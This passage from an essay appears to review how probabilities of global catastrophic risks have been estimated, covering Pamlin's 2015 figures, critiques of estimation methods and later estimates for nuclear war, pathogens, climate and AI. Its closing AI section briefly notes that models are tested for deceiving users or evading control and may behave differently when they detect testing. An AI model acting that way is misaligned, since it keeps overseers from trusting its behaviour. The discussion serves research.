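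The 2016 report also claimed that human extinction was over five times likelier than a car crash to kill a typical person. Geier (2016), in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes*, puts an American's chance of dying in a crash at one in 9,395 a year, or one in 120 over a lifetime. An extinction risk of one in 1,000 a year would be about nine times as high, so the arithmetic is fine, but the one in 1,000 figure is weak. Cook (2016), in *The end is nigh!*, reports that a mathematician criticised the calculations within days and that the researchers then had to add "nuance and context".

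The change of approach was complete by 2026. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* covers five risks: climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and near-Earth asteroids. Each risk has a two-page overview of its background, recent developments and governance, followed by an expert's article. The introduction's description of this format does not mention probabilities. In the foreword, Jens Orback, the Foundation's strategic adviser, uses the word "infinite" once, to describe natural resources that people wrongly imagined would never run out.

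This selection does not follow Pamlin's probabilities. Pandemics have no section of their own, although he gave them a 5 per cent chance of reaching the threshold, while asteroids are still included at 0.01 per cent. AI is included only in its military form, whereas Pamlin's estimate assumed a system that escapes human control. Treaties and joint programmes can address all five risks, which suits an organisation whose main interest is international cooperation. Orback calls them "five of the biggest risks", so the Foundation does not necessarily consider the omitted risks small.

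### How reviewers judged the methods

In 2020, Beard and colleagues published the most thorough assessment of figures like Pamlin's, a review of 67 claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard. They rated ten estimation methods on four criteria: rigour (how well a method uses the limited evidence), uncertainty (how well it measures and reports what people don't know), accessibility (how easily a small research group can apply it) and utility (how far its results help people choose policies and explain them).

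| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments, such as reasoning from our place in human history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks, which also model how failures depend on each other | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
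| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys that weight the better forecasters | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation with discussion | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method does well on every criterion. The ratings are also informal, and they changed over time. In their 2018 draft, Rowe and Beard rated extrapolation from data high for rigour and one person's judgement high for handling uncertainty, but two years later those ratings were low and very low, respectively.

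A dispute over influenza research shows why simple models lost so much standing. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated how often laboratory work on dangerous flu strains might start a pandemic. They counted four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, a rate of 0.2 per cent, and multiplied that rate by a 5 to 60 per cent chance that an infected worker would spread the virus widely. This gave a probability of between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent for each laboratory-year. Ron Fouchier, a virologist, used the same two-step model but reduced both numbers to allow for modern safety measures. He concluded that such an escape would happen far less often than once in 33 billion years. The two answers differ by a factor of more than ten million.

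Nearly half the sources in the review relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI. Beard and colleagues accept the use of opinion but complain that researchers rarely explain their reasoning or say how uncertain they are, often for fear of looking less credible. Their sharpest criticism is that researchers keep citing poor estimates when better ones exist.

They group the 2015 report with the structured methods, describing a "complex multi-layered process" of literature review, workshops and individual judgement, though it lacked repeated rounds of estimation. Elsewhere they criticise it for having no transparent method for establishing probabilities. That criticism is right, but their description of the process is too generous, because nothing in the report's executive summary connects the workshops with the probabilities. According to the summary, the two workshops,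 in Oxford and London, discussed which risks to include.

The 2018 draft makes the same mistake more plainly. Rowe and Beard classify Pamlin's figures for nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and asteroids as expert opinion and cite the workshops as the method, even though the asteroid figures rest largely on craters and astronomical surveys. Although their review warns against repeating weak estimates, they also copied a wrong reference along with the nuclear figure. They name two websites as its sources, but these come from an endnote that Pamlin cited by mistake, which belongs to a passage about monitoring diseases.

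Seth Baum, who had helped develop the method for choosing the twelve risks, published a reply in the journal *Futures*. Baum treats the chance of catastrophe as the probability of an initial event, such as a nuclear war, multiplied by the probability that its harm reaches the level of a civilisation collapse. The two probabilities require different research, because the second depends mostly on how well the survivors cope. Pamlin similarly uses two columns to separate crossing the threshold from never recovering, which is one stage later. In both cases there is far more evidence about the event than about what survivors would do.

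Baum also found that methods that are easier to use tend to give worse results. He added that decision-makers only sometimes need a probability. In an example from the 2015 report, preparations that could contain the damage from a supervolcano would probably also work after an asteroid impact, because both would darken the sky and ruin harvests. A government could decide to store food for either disaster without knowing which is more likely, though it would still need some idea of whether the combined danger justified the cost.

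Replying in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accept that there is a trade-off between rigour and ease of use, but maintain that researchers could easily improve on both. The 2015 report supports this, since Pamlin could have stated which source each figure came from and filled in the blank endnotes with very little effort.

### Later estimates

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the best-known later figures in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six. His numbers are his own judgements after surveying the evidence, and he warned readers not to treat them as completely objective.

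The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 came closer to the structured elicitation that Pamlin had promised. Its organisers asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, to estimate the probability of human extinction by 2100. Participants then spent months exchanging arguments and revising their answers. The table gives the medians.

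| Estimate | Outcome and period | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogens | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pamlin, 2015 | Infinite impact, 100 years | 0–10% | 0.005% | 0.01% | – |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe, 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | 3% | 17% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 1% | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% | 1% |

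Pamlin's nuclear figure now looks low. Later estimates are 15 to 110 times higher, and the real gap is larger, because the tournament's estimates cover only extinction, while Pamlin's figure also includes a permanent collapse with survivors. His figure for synthetic biology matches the superforecasters' and is a hundredth of the specialists'. For AI, every later estimate falls inside his range, which was wide enough to include almost any view. AI is the highest of the three risks in every later set of estimates, and even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is more than twice the total of Pamlin's other figures.

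Months of argument did little to bring the two groups together, and they disagreed most about AI. Superforecasters have a better record than most experts on short-term questions, but Beard and colleagues point out that their accuracy falls significantly on events more than a year ahead, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. When Rowe and Beard checked the online forecasting site Metaculus in February 2018, the median estimate from 96 participants was a 1 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. Those participants could never be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

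Estimates of the risk from pathogens depend heavily on the method, even when the same people make them. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk in several ways. In one, they started from an estimate that accidents in American research on potential pandemic viruses had a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic each year. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world, which gave 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year. They then guessed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential disaster, which gave a risk of 0.00016 to 0.008 per cent over a century.

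For biological warfare, they used the historical frequency of wars and assumed that one in ten attacks killing more than five billion people would end in extinction, which gives about 0.005 per cent per century. They also cited the 2008 Oxford survey, where the median for an engineered pandemic was 2 per cent. Their model-based results are fairly close to Pamlin's 0.01 per cent, and the survey median is far higher. But each model includes a guess about how a vast death toll would lead to extinction, so the agreement supports Pamlin's figure less than it appears to.

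Climate estimates diverge for a different reason. In 2018, John Halstead put the chance of warming on the scale of an existential catastrophe at about 3.5 per cent, 350 times Pamlin's figure for infinite impact. Halstead assumed that more than 10°C of warming would threaten humanity's existence and estimated the chance of reaching it. Pamlin's figure also depends on the chance that such warming leads to a collapse without recovery.

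Some later works collect existing estimates without adding new ones. The 2025 Cambridge review *Extinction of the human species* reports experts' judgements of likelihood where they are available, and says in its impact statement only that extinction may seem unlikely but "cannot be ruled out". Ord and the tournament's organisers have taken over estimating the probabilities of these risks, and the Foundation, which had asked for better estimates, now concentrates on governance.

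### What has changed for AI

The AI entry is the most outdated. In 2015 the Global Challenges Foundation called AI the risk "where least is known". Pamlin wrote that even people who thought AI possible could not describe a working system in detail, and that data were hard to get because nobody could simulate even a simple version. Neither statement is true in 2026. General-purpose AI systems write software, prove theorems and work through long tasks with little supervision. Researchers can run them thousands of times and record what they do.

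Pamlin suggested concentrating on two general factors, an AI's capability and whether its goals are compatible with human ones. Developers and outside evaluators now test both. They can check which dangerous tasks a model can do, and put it in situations where it might deceive its users or evade their control. Goals remain harder to measure than capability, partly because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

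Pamlin also had reason to complain that the only estimates came from a small group of enthusiasts. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, 38 to 51 per cent put the chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. The concern is no longer confined to a few people, though these are still opinions, and building AI systems does not make someone good at forecasting their effects over decades.

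The new evidence bears most on the lower end of Pamlin's range. In 2015 someone could defend a probability of zero by doubting that machines would ever have the necessary abilities, which is now much harder to do. The upper end depends on whether people can keep control of systems more capable than any that exist today. Tests of present models provide some evidence about that. Astronomers can calculate a rate of past impacts from craters, but there is no similar record of AI catastrophes.
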